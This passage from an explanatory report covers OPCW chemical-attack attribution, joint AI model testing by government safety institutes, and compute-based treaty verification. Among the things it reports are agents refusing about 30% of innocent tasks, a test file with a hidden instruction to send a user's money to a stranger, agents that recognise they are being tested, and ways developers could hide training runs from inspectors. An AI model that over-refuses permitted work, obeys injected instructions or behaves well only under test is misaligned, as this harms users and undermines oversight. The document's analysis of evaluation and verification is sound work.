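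The team's job is to establish the facts. In its fifth report, OPCW (2026) states that the team cannot assign criminal responsibility to individuals or make final findings that a state has broken the chemical weapons treaty. The team makes a finding when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe something, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The OPCW defended this as the usual standard for international fact-finding, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

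SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the team's five reports attribute to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. Three hit the village of Ltamenah in March 2017, and the others hit Kafr Zeita in 2016 and Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The fourth report attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State. The findings can be very specific. A passage from the first report, reprinted in Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020), identifies the type of aircraft that dropped a sarin bomb on 30 March 2017, its brigade, the airbase it came from and the model of the bomb.

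Assad's government rejected the findings and called the one on Saraqib "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). Russia has argued that the team is illegitimate because only the Security Council may assign blame. The team kept publishing, although none of its members entered Syria until February 2025, two months after Assad fell. That month, one member joined an OPCW delegation to Damascus (OPCW records the visit). Syria's new authorities cooperated with the investigation of Kafr Zeita. The findings also led the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's right to vote in April 2021, after the first two reports.

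This experience shows that investigators can reach detailed findings without the accused state's consent, which answers one common objection to a cyber body. But a cyber body would lack several of the team's advantages.

- Nearly every state, including Syria, has joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons. States have only voluntary norms for cyber operations, and those do not prohibit espionage. A cyber body might prove who broke into a ministry and still be unable to say that the intruder had broken a rule.
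- Syria's rebels had no helicopters, so evidence that a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder pointed strongly towards the government. Dozens of groups can use the same hacking tools, and the Olympic attackers showed how easily one group can copy another's code.
- The team takes on few cases and can take years over them. Its report on Kafr Zeita came out more than nine years after the attack. Hackers reuse their servers and tools, so cyber investigators would have to follow many groups continuously.
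- No major power had to fear that the team would expose its own operations in Syria's chemical attacks. The United States, Russia and China all run cyber operations.

A cyber body would also be a target. The American charges against the GRU officers include trying, in April 2018, to hack the OPCW while it was investigating a nerve agent poisoning in England. Investigators who held evidence from many victims would have to protect it from the states they were investigating.

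### Why no general body exists

As of 2026, groups of allied governments make joint accusations instead of relying on an international body. Kenny dates the practice from late 2017, when several Western states began to coordinate their statements. In the EU, an intelligence centre analyses the evidence, but each government decides whether to accuse another state. EU sanctions require unanimity and evidence that can survive a challenge in court. The EU imposed them on GRU Unit 74455 in July 2020 for the NotPetya attack.

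Kenny thought the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with Microsoft's support, could be the start of a private body for attributing cyberattacks. The institute has mostly helped vulnerable organisations and tracked attacks. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General proposed an independent mechanism to hold states accountable for malicious cyber operations. States did not include one when they designed the Global Mechanism, where any member could block such a proposal.

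The states that could make an international body work would gain less from it than others. Participants at Kenny's workshop thought smaller countries would want one because they cannot investigate attacks themselves. The countries with the best intelligence can already make their own accusations, and they want to keep their freedom to conduct cyber operations. Kenny warned that a body supported only by Western governments could end up publicly presenting accusations on their behalf. The United States has also opposed the kind of arms control treaty that gave the OPCW its authority.

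Reliable attribution would help third countries decide whom to believe, but some governments may doubt that it would change much else. Kuehn and colleagues see little evidence that public blame changes the behaviour of the main offenders. In February 2018, Britain blamed the GRU for the NotPetya attack, and in 2020 it reported that GRU hackers had scouted the organisers of the Tokyo Olympics.

A network of universities and companies would be the easiest proposal to try because it needs no treaty. It could start with old attacks, using only the evidence available at the time, and compare its conclusions with what governments later disclosed. That would give it a measurable record of accuracy before it had to accuse a state in a current dispute.

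## How do governments test AI models together?

Nine countries and the European Union have worked together on testing AI models since November 2024. They have published three joint exercises and, in July 2026, a guide to good testing. So far, they have learned more from the exercises about how to test models than about whether any model is safe.

### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI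 Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not mention safety. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became the network's coordinator.

The network's members describe its purpose differently. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute says that shared ways of understanding AI will build trust and help people adopt it. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources stresses accurate measurement, so that people can manage risks before AI systems cause harm. The American member is part of the standards agency NIST, whose *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation aims for technical practices that promote innovation,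 "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

These aims don't conflict much while the work is about grading methods and margins of error. But the American wording makes it hard to imagine China joining, and it gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust any methods the Network agrees on. Members can still test any Chinese model whose weights are public, because they can download it without permission.

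### One model, three scores

The pilot exercise was meant to check whether institutes that ran the same tests on the same model would get the same results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), and a set of questions in 14 languages (MMMLU). They knew the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to study the testing process.

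*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the same model scored 96.4% on maths when tested by the United States' institute, 94.8% when tested by Britain's and 89.9% when tested by Singapore's. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. To find the cause of the gap, they exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they had fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

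For the reading comprehension test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined its detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore, which supplied four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, which supplied none. A tester who wants to measure a model's best performance needs something like the American prompt, while one who wants to know how it performs for a casual user might prefer the British one.

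Only the American institute ran the multilingual test. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the examples the institute gave it showed reasoning in English whatever the language being tested, so the test itself may explain some of the gap.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led this part with Japan, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though not every prompt into every language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model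 into ignoring its rules. Singapore then ran them on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

Human graders judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable, and 74% of the other's. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages, which surprised the testers.

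The automated grader's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer because of the warnings, but the human reviewer rejected it.

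Human grading has its own problems. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether models respected the copyright on T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Britain led a separate test of hacking ability. Mistral Large attempted 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster.

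### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The agents had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and used simulated tools, such as email, so that they could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two models acted as agents, two other models graded them, and people graded them again.

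Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report average pass rates of about 46% for the larger agent and 23% for the smaller one, far below the scores in the second exercise. These rates don't mean that the agents did harm most of the time, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both how safe and how capable an agent is, and Seah and colleagues recommend separate scores for each type of task.

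The automated graders did worse than in the second exercise. Depending on the grader and the language, they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks and were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classed it as harmless.

In the British-led strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two other models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They first ran identical baseline tests and then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop also had almost no effect, though this may not be true of stronger models. Greater randomness in the output made one model perform worse. The full report identifies it as Model E, but the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*,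 a summary of the same work, identifies it as Model F. The labels are probably swapped in the summary, because the full report names Model E several times.

### Who runs the tests?

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the main tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each member did. Kenya contributed ten new fraud and phishing tasks to the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the graders followed Singapore's framework. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

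Canada is rich, so money can't be the whole explanation, and Adan and colleagues accept that either country may have chosen its role. But the arrangement has a drawback. In the third exercise, automated grades differed from human grades most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya was well placed to notice the errors in Swahili but did not control the grading software, and India, where most speakers of the other two languages live, is not in the Network. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. That would probably slow the exercises, but it would let Kenya repeat a test without asking Singapore.

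### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guide covers tests of ability graded by software or another model. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and gives only limited help with agents, so it is better suited to the pilot than to the two exercises that followed.

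Evaluators should first decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then look for a benchmark that measures it at the right level of difficulty, and consider whether the model might have seen the answers in training. They must grade every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The Network uses this rule to resolve the problem that the reading test raised in the pilot.

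An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only the questions used to tune them. The Network therefore suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators should also compare an automated grader's grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

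After a test, the testers should report how uncertain the score is, which version of the model they tested, who hosted it, what settings they used and whether its safeguards were on. They should keep full logs and a record of the settings they tried and rejected. They should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. The members had already agreed in February 2026 that the main findings should make sense to non-specialists.

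The members have not settled what an evaluator with little money should do first, or whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough. In February they also left open how much to publish when the details could help an attacker, and whether every test should start from a theory of how the harm would happen. Some institutes have since given their own answers. Canada's institute, for example, argues for being as open as possible except about dangerous details, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

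### How certain is a score?

The Network tells evaluators to balance the number of questions and repeated runs against the cost, but gives no formula. Suppose an agent attempts 156 tasks once each and passes 40% of them. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 156), or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 48%. The third exercise tested this many tasks per language, once each, so a gap of a few points between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference.

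Repeating the tasks helps, but only up to a point. A score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test and partly on luck in each attempt, and repetition reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the margin is:

1.96 × √[(B + W ÷ k) ÷ n]

B is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose a model always solves a quarter of the tasks, never solves another quarter, and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Its average score is 50%, and B and W are both 0.125.

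| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±7.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±7.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.4 |

Testers learn much more from 500 attempts if they spread them over 500 different tasks than if they repeat a smaller set. Going from five attempts per task to ten hardly helps, and the British-led strand of the third exercise found much the same with real models. On one of its two benchmarks, about half the tasks gave different results between attempts, so a single run would have been a poor guide to any particular task.

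Following the advice to hold back 20–30% of the questions makes a small benchmark's results less precise. A quarter of 156 tasks is 39, and scoring a model on only those would widen the margin in the first example from about 8 points to about 15. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few questions might do better to tune the prompts on a different benchmark.

These calculations cannot reveal a mistake in the test method. The maths benchmark in the pilot has 1,319 questions, so Singapore's first score of 89.9% had a margin of error of only about 1.6 points, yet the corrected score was more than six points higher. Singapore found the problem because two other institutes had run the same test and got different results, which is probably the best argument for joint testing. A lenient grader also skews the score, and adding more questions does not correct this.

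### Why a good score is not a certificate

Joint testing can give governments methods that they all understand and scores that another institute can check. It is better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't, because a model that refuses 156 times to hand over a stranger's bank details may still comply when someone words the request differently. The Network warned in 2025 against reading its language and hacking results as a sign that a model was unsafe or "appropriate for release".

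Some models can also tell when they are being tested, as the UN Panel warned. In the third exercise, one task told an agent to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, called it a simulation and added a warning about using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to know that its surroundings weren't real. This awareness can make an agent look less safe than it is, if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake, or safer, if it behaves well only for the test.

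Evaluators can make a model less likely to recognise a test by building more realistic tools. They can also search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, and the Network wants them to report any they find. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the Network acknowledges that measuring this is an open research problem.

The exercises also provide little information about the newest systems. All the models the Network named were already public, and governments can test a model before its release only if the developer grants access. However, companies take some notice of the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has cited the second exercise as evidence that safeguards against jailbreaking are weak in several languages.

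### After the third exercise

Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise by October 2026. Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee. This followed up on a finding from the third exercise that agents can mishandle sensitive information even when nobody is attacking them.

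The main government agreement on testing since the Seoul meeting is national, not international. In August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The Network's members plan to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents.

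## Could an international inspectorate verify claims about AI?

International inspectors could probably check whether a country's declared data centres have enough chips to train a very large AI model. They would struggle to show that the country has no undeclared data centres, or that a model below an agreed size is harmless. No treaty gives anyone the right to carry out such checks, and outsiders can examine what companies keep private only with the companies' permission.

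How hard a claim is to verify depends on who makes it. A developer might state that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, or that AI is not yet doubling the speed of its research. To check either claim, an outsider needs access to the model, the company's records and its staff. A state might promise that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size. Inspectors would need a treaty that let them confirm what the state had declared and look anywhere in the country for what it had left out.

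### How nuclear inspectors check a promise

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked promises of this kind for decades. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement promises not to turn its nuclear material into weapons. It declares all the material it has, along with the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant keeps accounts and takes stock periodically, and the operator works out how much is missing:

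Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and leave cameras and seals that would show if anyone had moved material between visits. The accounts and the measurements rarely match exactly because no measurement is perfect, so inspectors check whether measurement error could explain the difference.

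Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect a loss of that size before the state could turn it into a weapon, which for separated plutonium means within about a month. This is hard at a big plant. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear within the measurement error, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason inspectors also use the cameras and seals.

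Checking a state's accounts does not help if the state leaves part of its programme out of them. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that Iraq had never shown the earlier inspectors.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. A state that does must declare more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

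Inspectors can expose a false declaration but cannot force a state to stop what it was hiding. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have settled the question. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but the country went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

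### What has a counterpart in AI?

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and note that its supply chain is concentrated. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A state could declare its data centres, and inspectors could compare the serial numbers of the chips inside with the manufacturers' sales records. A register of chips built this way would have gaps from the start, because smugglers have already got advanced chips past American export controls and China also makes its own.

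Inspectors cannot account for model weights as they do for nuclear material, which is missing from a plant once someone removes it. If someone copies a model, the original is still there, so no stocktaking would reveal the theft. The copy can also fit on a portable drive. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which three governments tested together in 2024, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An inspectorate could therefore hope to control the making of new models, but not the spread of existing ones.

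AI also leaves no physical traces like those inspectors collect by wiping walls. A data centre that trained a forbidden model last spring may now be using the same chips to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to rely on records, which an operator could forge.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to make forgery harder. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including the data, and inspectors could repeat a few short stretches of it to see whether they arrived at the same weights. This would take far less computation than the original run. But inspectors would still have to account for every chip, since a developer could do forbidden training on chips that saved no fingerprints.

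### The arithmetic of compute

Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a chip could deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is about what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves when it works at 40% of its top speed. A run at the limit would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site would need about 40 megawatts. Inspectors could find a site like that from electricity records, satellite images or chip sales, and could then count the chips there.

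Most treaty proposals would set the limit lower. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how many of these chips a run at each limit would take.

| Limit (operations) | Where it appears | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | The lowest treaty proposal | 29 | Less than one |
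| 10²³ | A treaty proposal | 2,900 | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | A treaty proposal | 29,000 | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | A treaty proposal and the EU's AI Act | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 2.9 million | 29,000 |

A single chip could exceed the lowest of these limits, 10²¹ operations, in a month. Inspectors could not enforce that limit by visiting data centres, because they would have to watch every university laboratory and many private offices. With a limit of 10²⁵ or more, they would only have to inspect large sites, but smaller models would be unregulated.

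Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for. They could borrow the IAEA's method and draw up a balance of operations. A site with 100,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The operator would declare how many it used for training, experiments and serving customers, and how long the chips stood idle. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would use 29% of the site's capacity, which would be hard to hide in the accounts. At a site with a million chips it would use only 2.9%, so the accounts would have to be very accurate, which is the same problem the IAEA has with plutonium plants.

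A developer could also start and finish a 100-day run between two annual inspections, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring or records they could trust.

### Ways around the count

A developer could spread a run over several sites. Ten data centres with 2,900 chips each would draw about four megawatts apiece, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. The sites would have to keep exchanging updates, and slow connections might leave the chips waiting. If this halved their useful output, the run would take 200 days instead of 100, or need twenty sites. A government determined to cheat could accept the delay or pay for the extra sites. An inspectorate would therefore have to add up the compute at all the sites a developer controls, including rented ones.

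A developer could also stay below a chip threshold by training for longer. With 10,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so a rule that covered only sites with more than 20,000 chips would not apply to the run.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they weaken the limit even if everyone is honest. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach a given level of ability. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, or 3,200 chips for 100 days. The treaty's members would have to cut the limit to a ninth to keep catching models of that ability. One proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have states meet at least once a year to revise the limit, and other researchers suggest a revision "every couple of months". By comparison, the IAEA took six years after the Gulf War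 to agree on the Additional Protocol in 1997, and the danger posed by eight kilograms of plutonium has hardly changed since then.

The count also depends on which compute it includes. Experts disagree about whether to count only initial training or also the compute used to refine and run a model. A developer could stay under a limit that covered only initial training by moving work into the later stages.

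Other measures don't solve the problem. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the number of weights, which is harder to monitor than compute, and the quality of the training data, for which no standard measure exists. A limit on what a model can do would address the actual concern most directly, but verifying it would again require inspectors to evaluate models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent example of an outside check on a developer involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. That limit matters because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is a plausible cause.

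METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks checking how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. METR called its access unprecedented and, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), said it covered training data on several stages of development, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

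METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times, and its team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is that an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

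METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That is a problem for a treaty based on compute, because inspectors who only counted chips would have seen nothing unusual while the pace of progress doubled.

The public cannot check most of this. According to the opening statement of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table showing what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted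 that the redactions made them harder to check.

Even so, the access was useful because METR could compare Anthropic's public statement with a private version of the same document. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research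 right now*, 2026). In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR has also disagreed with the company, finding in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The terms of its reviews have varied, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter review from October, states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

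A treaty inspectorate would need stronger guarantees that companies could not drop parts of an inspection at will. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. A nuclear plant operator cannot cancel part of an inspection without its government having to explain itself to the IAEA.

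Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. He is right about the authority, but the assessment led to a finding less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own public statement, so he probably underrates what a team can do with access alone.

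Verification can be credible even when the evidence is secret. The IAEA keeps most of its inspection data confidential, but governments can accept its conclusions because they oversee it through a board and because the inspected state does not choose what the inspectors report. Anthropic controlled the evidence in its own case, and no government or other outside body saw the unredacted version on the public's behalf. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

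### Who would pay the verifiers?

Several American states have begun to turn arrangements like METR's into law. They use independent verification organisations, which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. A new version would need a new check, and a system that is safe for drafting emails might still need another check before an employer used it to screen job applicants.

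The laws differ in how much they require:

- California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers, but no developer has to use one.
- Connecticut can select up to five organisations for a pilot programme.
- Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, covering catastrophic risks.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

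Either the developer pays the evaluator or the evaluator raises its own money. A developer that pays its evaluator can hire a different one after an unwelcome finding. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. METR avoids it by relying on donations, although it accepts free use of the companies' models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Donations might support a few investigations a year, but probably not regular checks on every large developer. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture.

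Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out, without making taxpayers pay. A common fund would pay qualified organisations to do the work. A compulsory fee on developers seems the most practical way to finance it, as long as developers could not choose their verifier or withhold the fee. All four writers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in seeing this market grow, but the problem they describe is real.

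An international body could instead, most obviously, be funded by governments, as the IAEA is. The United States and China would presumably pay the most and could threaten to stop. The inspectorate could keep its costs down by leaving routine work to national verifiers and checking a sample of it, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how countries supervise their airlines.

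### The case for inspectors

An inspectorate could help rivals keep a promise that each wants to make but fears the others will break. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described embedded evaluators as the key step toward verifying promises to slow down. Countries would face the same problem. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs but neither could check on the other, each would have reason to fear that it was the only one complying.

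Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted inspectors before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. They checked what left the factories and did not need to see how the factories worked. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise count chips and measure electricity use without reading anyone's code.

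Inspectors could be useful without catching every violation. A government planning a secret training run would have to obtain chips outside the register, hide its electricity use and rely on hundreds of engineers to keep quiet. Even a moderate chance of discovery might deter it, particularly if it could get most of what it wanted legally. Deterrence would be weaker if leaders believed the winner of the AI race would gain a permanent advantage, because no later penalty would matter much.

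Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Some expect governments to need convincing evidence that a model is dangerous before they intervene. Others, whom Scholefield and colleagues also cite, would make developers show that their models are safe. An inspectorate would have far more power under the second rule because a company that withheld evidence would fail the inspection, whereas METR can only report that it lacks evidence.

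### Secrets, spies and the missing treaty

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. In AI the secret may be a training method that fits in a few sentences, and an inspector who learned it would remember it. Older treaties protect secrets in ways that would not suit AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in, but AI inspectors would need to see what is on the computers. Counting chips from outside avoids the problem but cannot show what the chips are doing.

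Governments also fear that inspectors will be spies. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A state could reject particular inspectors, as it can with the IAEA's, but that wouldn't help if it suspected all of them. States kept military AI out of the UN Panel's mandate, and they would be even less willing to open a military data centre to foreigners. If the treaty exempted military sites, a government could cheat by putting its chips there.

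The technology is not ready either. Evaluators cannot certify a model as safe, and nobody has tested Shavit's method, or anything like it, in a working data centre whose operator was trying to cheat. METR worked with a company that had invited it and supplied most of the data, and a hostile state would be much harder to inspect. Governments might also trust a weak inspectorate and relax, as some did with Iraq before 1991.

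Above all, there is no agreement for inspectors to verify. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thought in 2024 that nobody had made the case for an agency with such powers. Chan and Huamani write that the American government has encouraged companies to regulate themselves. Amodei himself considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely, and says the democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Each side would want to stay free to set its own pace until it trusted the inspections, but nobody will build an inspection system on the scale required until a treaty funds it.

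Scientists have got around this obstacle once. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The group ran three international trials of a monitoring network, the last starting in 1995, and states adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network that grew out of the trials detected all six of North Korea's tests. A similar group for AI could start with a data centre that holds no secrets and trains a model whose weights are already public. One team would try to hide a forbidden run in the data centre's accounts, and another would try to find it.

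## When does an expert recommendation become an obligation?

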